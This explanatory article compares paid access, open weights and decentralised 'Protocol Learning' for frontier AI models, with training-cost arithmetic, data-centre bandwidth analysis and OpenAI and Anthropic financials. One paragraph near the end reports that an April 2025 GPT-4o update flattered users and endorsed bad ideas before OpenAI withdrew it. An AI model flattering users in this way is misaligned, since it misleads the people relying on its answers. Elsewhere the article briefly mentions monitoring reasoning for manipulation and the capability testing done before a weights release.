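# Why frontier AI models are trained centrally and then sold or released, and whether decentralised training is a viable third way

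## Three ways to build and distribute a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. Nearly always, one organisation trains it on machines it owns or rents, then makes it available to the public in one of two ways. Most often the developer keeps the model on its own servers and charges for access, as the American company Anthropic does with its Claude models. Customers use the model through an application such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send the model requests and receive its answers. Less often the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model.

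In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long (2024) described these two routes and proposed a third, which he called Protocol Learning. Under this approach, many computer owners, who need not know or trust one another, train a model together over the internet and receive ownership shares in it in proportion to the computing they contribute. The term was then only a few months old. Long's company, Pluralis Research, had used it that October in the title of a blog post, *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (2024). A version of the paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, has the same three-way division but calls the third approach "Decentralized Learning".

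Long has a stake in the answer because he founded Pluralis to build the third way. He reports in *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) that the company had raised $7.6 million for it. He argues that paid access leaves frontier models with a handful of very large companies, and that published weights cannot be a lasting counterweight because a developer cannot keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make. He favours the third way because he thinks payment could draw more computing power into a shared network than any single company controls.

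The scheme combines the choice of who owns the training machines with the choice of what happens to the weights afterwards. Paid access and published weights differ only in the second choice, while Protocol Learning differs from them in both. The scheme omits decentralised training with published weights, although Long himself mentions an example, the volunteer project Hivemind, whose participants train models over the internet and let anyone take the finished weights. Such a model has to bring in money in the same way as any other model with published weights.

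### What training and serving involve

A large language model consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. Anyone who holds all the weights can run and alter the model, so it matters a great deal who holds them.

Pre-training sets most of the weights. The model learns from a vast body of text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Reinforcement learning then refines the model. The model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights so that rewarded answers become more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic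 check, such as whether a piece of code works. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests. It has become a larger share of the cost because developers now train models to work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

All training comes down to one step, which the machines repeat many thousands of times:

1. The model reads a batch of text and makes its predictions.
2. The training software computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the predictions were.
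3. Working backwards through the layers, it calculates for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This list, with one entry per weight, is the gradient.
4. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

No single chip can do this fast enough for a large model, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, every participant holds the whole model, computes a gradient on its own share of the data, and shares the result so that all can apply the average. In model parallelism, each participant holds only part of the model, perhaps a few layers, and passes its intermediate results to whoever holds the next part. Within a company's own data centre this is an engineering choice, but among strangers it also determines who owns the model, because data parallelism leaves every participant with a complete copy they can keep. Long's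 third way therefore needs model parallelism over connections far slower than those inside a data centre, which he still described in 2025 as an unsolved research problem.

### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models lack the things that make software open source, which limits what outsiders can do with them. People often call any downloadable model "open source" anyway.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, has also written one for AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If some of the data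 cannot be shared, the developer can instead provide a full description of its origin and selection.

Meta's Llama models are not fully open, because their licence restricts use and Meta published the code for running them but not the code for training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of access, from fully private to fully open, and open weights come fifth. Below them are hosted applications, ordinary API access, and API access that lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The two levels above also include data and code, one with restrictions on use and one without. A company can release different models at different levels. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 and in August 2025 also published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

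In *A Third Path*, Long adds his own requirement for open source, that others can take part in making the next version. Nobody outside Meta can help train the next Llama, and repeating the training of the last one would take millions of dollars. He therefore concluded in March 2025 that "there is no open-source AI".

That claim was too strong, or soon became so. Marin, an open lab that began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and experiments as it goes, including the failures, and invites anyone to contribute. It released a model with 8 billion weights in May 2025, followed by one with 32 billion. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a single person kept the larger run going on most days. Contributors bring ideas and code, but the training still ran on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. And 32 billion weights is about a twentieth of the 671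 billion in DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published the weights without the data. So Long's complaint holds at the scale he cares about, where the obstacle is money.

Open weights are still very useful without the rest. Researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can run it without sending records to a third party, and a small company can adapt it to a language that the developer neglected. Users also give up little capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. Such a small lead is a problem for the developer that holds it.

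### Fixed costs, serving costs and the price

Training is a fixed cost. The developer spends an amount F before the first customer arrives, and F stays the same however many customers come. Serving costs c for each unit sold. At a price p, every unit leaves p − c to pay down the cost of training, so after Q units the developer's profit is (p − c)Q − F. That reaches zero when

Q = F / (p − c).

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to serve. The developer earns $6 per million tokens and breaks even after selling about 167 trillion. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the same model with no training bill to recover, so they can profit at any price above their serving cost. If they push the price down to $4.50, the developer earns only 50 cents per million tokens and has to sell 2,000 trillion to break even. A price drop of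 a little over half has raised the break-even volume twelvefold. The developer would also have to sell all of those tokens itself, because it earns nothing on what its rivals serve.

A developer in that position can still break even if F is small or if it has income from elsewhere. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an analysis of AI model prices, puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million. With F at $5.4 million, even a margin of 50 cents per million tokens breaks even after about 11 trillion tokens, although that figure covers only training and leaves out earlier research. If publishing the weights brings in G through another business, such as advertising or cloud hosting, the developer has only F − G left to recover from selling tokens. Long accepts that releasing weights makes sense for a company that is behind and wants developers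 to adopt its models, but he expects the practice to end once investors want a return. He gave no date, and companies were still publishing strong models in 2026.

Keeping the weights private does not guarantee that a developer recovers its costs either. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had revenue of about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 in which GPT-5 was its flagship. Computing for inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate it would have needed some ten months to earn the money back, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three. These are outside estimates from press reports, and the choice of which research to charge to GPT-5 is partly arbitrary. OpenAI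 also sells subscriptions and serves many users for free, so its accounts do not translate directly into a price per token. Still, the example shows that a developer has to reach Q before a better model takes its customers, which the formula leaves out.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that releasing a model's weights caps what closed sellers can charge for a given quality, even if few customers switch, because all of them could. Its clearest case is DeepSeek-V3, whose performance is broadly comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the API price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that a training cost 1% higher went with an inference price only 0.43% higher. With 18 observations, this is weak evidence, but it fits the theory, since a seller cannot raise its price merely because its model was expensive to make.

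Usage data point the other way. *State of AI* (2026), a study of about 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Closed models kept the high-value work at high prices, while open models took the high-volume, low-priced work. But the study compares different models, and customers may have good reasons to stay with a more expensive one. In my invented example, many hosts sell the same model, so those reasons mostly disappear.

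A developer has weaker protection when its rivals sell the same model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured the same open-weight models at competing hosts and still found differences in speed, reliability and answer quality, with the more expensive hosts consistently faster. A developer that runs its own model unusually well can therefore charge somewhat more than the cheapest host, but this advantage is modest compared with a billion-dollar training bill.

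Participants in a shared training run also have to recover F, which they have spent on electricity and the use of their machines. If the finished weights get out, a company with an efficient data centre can serve the model at a lower c than a scattered network can. Competition could then push p below the network's c, and the network could not recover F at any volume. Long therefore makes it a condition of the third way that nobody can ever assemble the full weights for less than the cost of training the model again. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed how to achieve this. Users would pay the network for access, much as they pay for an API today, and the fees would go to the people who trained the model. Pluralis now describes the aim as models that a global network of participants develops, trains, serves and collectively owns.

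Who collects the fees also affects who can withdraw a model. The owner of an API can switch it off or change the model behind it at any time. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, because hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their own copy but not the copies people have already made. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, argues for release but calls it irreversible. A protocol model would keep running as long as enough participants kept its parts online, which Long regards as the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal.

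The table sets out the three ways, with the third as Long proposes it.

| | Paid access | Open weights | Protocol Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | One organisation, on machines it owns or rents | One organisation, on machines it owns or rents | Many independent owners of computers, under shared rules |
| Who holds the weights | The developer | Anyone who downloads them | Each participant holds a part and nobody holds the whole |
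| Who pays | Investors at first, then users through fees | The developer and its backers for training; users for hosting or their own hardware | Participants, with their computing; then users through fees |
| Who earns | The developer | Any company that hosts the model, including the developer | Participants, in proportion to what they contributed |
| Who can withdraw the model | The developer, at any time | Nobody, once others have copies | No single participant; enough of them would have to leave |

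## Why large training runs happen in data centres with one owner

A single organisation nearly always controls the machines that train a frontier model, partly because the chips in a run exchange far more data than an ordinary internet connection can carry. The other reasons are money, power and secrecy, and they still apply when a company links distant sites with its own cables.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

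In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine waits after each batch until all of them have exchanged gradients, so one slow connection holds up the whole run. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes these waits as a sequence of barriers. They keep the copies of the model from drifting apart, because every copy starts each step with the same weights and applies the same update.

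The traffic grows with the number of weights. The research organisation Epoch AI (2025), in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, calculated how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 in this way over home internet connections:

1. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
2. The model has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits each, the gradient comes to about 21 trillion bits. A participant has to send its own gradient and receive the combined one, so each update moves about 43 trillion bits.
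3. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits (60 million bits) per second. At that speed one update takes about 8 days.
4. At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years.

The estimate is rough. Most homes download faster than they upload, and developers can send gradients at lower precision. But even if communication were ten times faster, it would take 500 years, not counting computation.

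The links between GPUs in Microsoft's newest data centres run at 800 gigabits per second, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025). That is about 13,000 times the home upload speed. One link would carry the 43 trillion bits in 54 seconds. In practice the training software divides the gradient among many chips, and a thousand links working at once would take about a twentieth of a second.

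A developer cannot get around this by making fewer, larger updates. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which way to move the weights, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the estimate and most of the extra computing is wasted.

A model of this size also does not fit on one chip, so developers have to split the model itself across chips, which takes even more communication. The most demanding form of this model parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, splits the arithmetic within a single layer. The chips then have to exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers do this only over the fastest connections. In Microsoft's design, these are the links inside a rack of 72 GPUs, which are about 18 times as fast as the links between racks. Large runs combine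 several methods. The developers of Falcon-180B split the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the arithmetic within layers 8 ways, across 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

Some newer methods let each participant train alone for many steps and synchronise rarely, which greatly reduces traffic with some loss of quality. Frontier developers have mostly paid for fast links instead.

### Money, power and control of the run

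Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale AI site costs about $30 billion. A large company can raise that money against the income it expects from its models, but a loose group of computer owners has no shared balance sheet to borrow against.

The company that trains the model often does not own the site, however. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to the computing hardware at each large site, and Epoch AI also lists who owns the hardware and who uses it. These were the three largest sites by power in November 2026:

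| Site | Hardware owner | Users | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | about 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | about 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | about 824 MW |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. "One owner" usually means that one company owns the hardware at a site and one developer, which may be a tenant, directs the training run.

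Electricity contracts help to explain this arrangement. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, reports that utilities hesitate to sign very large contracts because demand for AI could fall or a young company could go bankrupt. It suggests this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on bigger partners to build data centres for them. Connecting a load of more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, and Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to build off-grid supply. A scattered network has an advantage here because someone with a few GPUs can plug them in without asking a utility.

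Ordinary synchronous training also works best on identical chips, because faster chips have to wait for slower ones. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) states that frontier training has traditionally required identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation. A single buyer can order a hundred thousand of the same chip, while independent participants bring whatever they have.

In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart, one with NVIDIA chips and two with AMD chips, synchronising the sites only occasionally. The run kept going when sites dropped out and lost none of its data. But the model reached a perplexity of 34.7 on text it had not seen, against 28.2 for a model they trained centrally. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The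 model had only 0.6 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap would be at frontier scale.

Companies also want to keep their methods secret. Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, note that frontier companies are investing billions in computing and release very little about how their large runs work. In a joint run, participants would have to see at least some of the code and data. A developer can protect its methods by contract when it trains on another company's hardware, as Anthropic can with Amazon, but nobody can enforce a contract like that against thousands of strangers.

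A developer with its own large site can also run more experiments. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Most of that capacity is useful for experiments before the final run, and a developer that controls it can stop a failing experiment and start another the same day. This speed matters a great deal when a model may lead the market for only a few months.

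Finally, one organisation is responsible for the result, which makes faults easier to trace within the company. In *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026), Li, Golden and colleagues, who worked on Meta's training systems, considered only communication methods that leave the training arithmetic unchanged, to avoid complicating the model team's debugging. If the model learned badly, that team could look for the cause in its own work. Customers and regulators also know whom to contact. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI depend on frontier training staying with a few large companies.

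### Spreading one company's run over many sites

Ordinary training needs too much bandwidth for home connections, but it could still be spread across distant sites. Epoch AI's October 2025 study illustrates this with a worked design for a 10-gigawatt run. The study calls the design "decentralized", but one company would control every site, so it is centralised training over a large area.

The article's worked design has 23 sites, each next to an existing gas power plant in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable would connect them. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which at 30% of their peak speed would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). That is about 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

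Epoch AI imagines using this to train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens. It's a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of the weights, here 4 trillion, take part in processing any one token. The design uses data parallelism between sites, so the question is whether they can combine their gradients quickly enough after each batch:

- Extrapolating from published research, Epoch AI takes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. That makes about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.
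- It allows 250 milliseconds for each exchange, so that the run takes at most about 5% longer than it would at one site.
- Light in fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds for the 4,800 km.
- At 16 bits per number, the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits (1,150 trillion bits). Links of 6 petabits per second carry that in about 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit. No link between data centres comes close to 6 petabits per second today, and the MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries a thirtieth of that. But Epoch AI estimates that this capacity would cost $410 million ($290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches), compared with some $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

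That budget is probably too low because it does not list the optical modules that send each 800-gigabit channel down the fibre. The design would need about 7,500 of them at each end of all 23 links, which would cost about $3.5 billion at an assumed $10,000 each. This is several times Epoch AI's figure for the whole network, but still under 2% of the cost of the buildings and servers, so the conclusion still holds.

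Batch size matters more. If the developer were limited to batches of 63 million tokens, the size DeepSeek used, it would need an update every 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would take nearly as long as the computing. The run could then last up to 80% longer. The 1.1 billion token figure extrapolates a published trend well beyond its data, and Epoch AI suspects that the leading companies have better, unpublished measurements.

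The design may also not divide the work in the best way. Li and colleagues found that exchanging gradients between buildings suits dense models, in which every weight takes part in every calculation. In mixture-of-experts models, gradient traffic grows with the number of experts, so with enough experts it becomes better to put different layers in different buildings. Epoch AI's imagined model has 72 trillion weights, with only 4 trillion active at a time, so splitting it by layer might well be better. That would be a reason to change the design, but not to give up on training across distant buildings.

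Epoch AI still expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they split a run between distant sites. Each long-distance link can fail, and splitting a run complicates the software that schedules, synchronises and saves it. The company also needs permits and skilled workers in many places instead of one. A single site is also safer if training methods change, because any method that works across distant sites also works within one, but the reverse is not true. Companies would therefore split a run mainly when no single place can supply the power. Epoch AI thinks this will happen above about 10 gigawatts, with individual sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

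### What companies have built

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 80,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026 (the H100 is an NVIDIA chip used as a common unit). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The largest planned site it tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A 10-gigawatt design would need about 7.7 gigawatts for computing, after cooling and other overheads, and New Carlisle has about a seventh of that today. Epoch AI's estimates are based on satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be different.

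Microsoft opened a Fairwater data centre in Atlanta in October 2025 and announced the following month that a private fibre network linked it to the company's Wisconsin campus. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* gives the distance as roughly 700 miles, which light in fibre covers in about 6 milliseconds. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it needed a second location because of land and power, and that the sites will work together on the same training job.

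Microsoft's announcement came well before its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites could train a model together. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had no computing capacity as late as January 2026 and about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had finished the first data centre there, and *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reported that it was connected to the Atlanta site. Microsoft's announcement named no model trained across both. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The network is also useful without such a run, because Microsoft can move separate jobs to whichever site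 has room.

Some frontier runs have used more than one building. *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, collects what the companies have said. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites. Each group of 4,096 Google chips held a copy of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients synchronously. OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, another page of the notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary computing power "was not available as part of one cluster". The notes don't include the distances between sites or clusters for either run.

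Li and colleagues describe how Meta pre-trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta kept the work that needs the most communication within one zone of a building, split the model's layers across zones in the same building, and exchanged gradients between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed from one building to another. Messages between buildings nearly always arrived within 85 microseconds, so the fibre between them could be at most about 17 km long. To test greater distances, Li and colleagues trained much smaller models over up to 500 km of fibre on spools and simulated larger runs.

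In 2025 NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart, so the engineering works at some scale. No company appears to have confirmed a frontier run over a similar distance. The known frontier runs split between sites are Gemini and GPT-4.5, at distances the companies haven't given, and Llama 4, in buildings close together.

In every one of these runs, a single organisation chose the data, ran the software in all the buildings and could stop the run at any time. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design also depends on one organisation controlling every site, because it would leave a complete copy of the weights at each of the 23. A single company can accept that, but 23 independent firms would run into the cost-recovery problem that led Long to insist on weights nobody can assemble. Private fibre lets a developer spread a run over thousands of kilometres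 while keeping control of the run and the weights.

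## OpenAI and Anthropic: selling access and keeping the weights

OpenAI and Anthropic both earn their money by selling access to models on servers they control. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has worked this way since it launched Claude. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory that published much of its work and became more closed in stages between 2019 and 2023.

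### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It said people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months. In August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

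GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, and OpenAI never put them up for download. When it opened an API that June, it gave three reasons for selling access instead. Sales would help pay for its research, including safety work. The models were so expensive to run that few outsiders could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, but it could not take back weights people already had. By then it also had investors to consider. In 2019 it had set up a subsidiary that could pay them a limited return, and Microsoft had put in $1 billion.

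OpenAI also stopped describing how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It left the model's size, training data and methods out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become the more important one. He also called the company's earlier openness a mistake.

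The idea that OpenAI should become less open came before its revenue, so having something to sell doesn't fully explain the change. In January 2016, when OpenAI had no product and no investors, Sutskever wrote in an email to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building advanced AI. OpenAI published that email in 2024, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, so it had a motive for choosing it.

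OpenAI partly returned to releasing weights in 2025. In January DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit soon afterwards that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not their highest priority. In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a licence that allows commercial use.

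OpenAI said it wanted to serve developers who need to run a model on their own hardware, and people in poorer countries who cannot afford hosted models. It also wanted the open models that the world builds on to come from the United States, at a time when the strongest were Chinese. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. Even then, the model stayed below the level that OpenAI's rules class as high risk.

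Publishing gpt-oss cost OpenAI very little. The company reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, not counting research already done for its paid models. The model roughly matched o4-mini, one of those paid models, on OpenAI's main reasoning tests, but OpenAI replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT with GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss.

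### What selling access brings in

Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's spending in that half-year. Customers paid Anthropic nearly seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving them. It can charge that much largely because nobody else can host Claude without its consent. Anthropic spent another $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partner fees, most of it for the cloud companies that resell Claude. Paid access also finances the next model. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion, or 36 cents of every dollar customers paid, on computing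 for training, research and its own use of its models.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its 2025 figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the statement as reported rather than filed. OpenAI's figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from an investor presentation that unnamed people described to journalists. The revenue figure is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg story that cites one of these people. The operating loss is from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which cites a report by The Information.

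| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.06 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion at the end of October | about $50 billion at the end of November |
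| Where the figures come from | The company's own filing; the 2026 quarters are unaudited | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |

Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects a short period's sales over a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve months of current subscriptions, so one strong month raises the figure a lot. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reported, based on the company's disclosures, that Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October.

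OpenAI's run rate is less certain. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). But a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion two months later, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The lower figure fits a $10 billion quarter much better. Axios's sources may have been describing the forecast, or counting differently.

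I have left net losses out of the table because they are a poor measure of the business. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94 billion of that to an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and as Anthropic's valuation rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

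Anthropic funds some of its spending with money from investors and lenders rather than customers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the company expected to raise about $104.8 billion, after fees, from its listing in November and a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies. The seven include Google and Nvidia, which also sell it computing or chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes another source of funding, in which a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the investors' money returns to them as payment for computing.

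### How long a model takes to pay for itself

According to Anthropic's accounts, the company had about $10.7 billion of first-half revenue left after covering the cost of serving customers, sales and partners. It spent about $11.4 billion on everything else, mostly research and development. At that pace, it needs a little over six months of sales to cover six months of total spending.

Anthropic also has about six months to make its money from each model. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, quotes a disclosure that model versions released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. OnlyCFO therefore doubts that Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% compares well with those of ordinary software companies, which can sell one product for years. Counting half of research and development as a cost of sales would lower the margin to about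 55%. The newsletter says that the choice of half is arbitrary, but some such adjustment seems right to me.

The six-month comparison understates the return on Anthropic's current models because it counts the cost of developing their successors against them. The models on sale in early 2026 came mostly from earlier, smaller budgets. Anthropic spent about $9.4 billion in total in the second half of 2025, including the cost of serving customers, which is less than the $10.7 billion it kept from sales in the next six months. So its recent models probably did pay for themselves. The company breaks even rather than making a profit because it is already paying for more expensive models, which it can keep doing as long as sales grow about as fast as research spending.

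In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to buying $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs considerably more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

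Long contracts are cheaper, but they commit Anthropic to payments years ahead. Its commitments came to $900.9 billion by November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. If sales stayed at October's pace of $81 billion a year and a fifth still went on partners and marketing, Anthropic would have about $65 billion left, less than the $70.7 billion due, even before salaries. It therefore needs sales to grow to pay for what it has already ordered.

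Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are also much firmer than its customers' commitments to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven computing deals worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. Amodei has said that if a company plans for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grows only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and with the money from the listing it could survive a bad year or two.

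OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It spent nearly $21 billion in the third quarter to earn $10 billion. According to PYMNTS, about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI has introduced advertising to earn something from the more than one billion who pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 had not earned back its research cost by the time Google arguably overtook it. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February, CNBC reported that the company was giving investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. Both sums are far more than its present sales could pay for.

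### Safety reasons and business reasons

Income alone is reason enough for both companies to keep their weights private. Doing so helps them maintain their prices and prevents rivals from studying or adapting the models. Investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars also expect a return. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it also hid the model's raw intermediate steps from users. It cited competitive advantage, user experience, and the wish to monitor those steps for signs of manipulation.

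The safety argument for selling access is that a developer can still change or withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. An API also lets a developer decide who can use a model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, for work such as cybersecurity and biomedical research, while the public gets Fable 5.2, a variant of the same model. OpenAI similarly restricts the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

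A company that sees the requests sent to its model can spot attempts at misuse and fix the weaknesses they exploit. It also learns which tasks customers will pay for.

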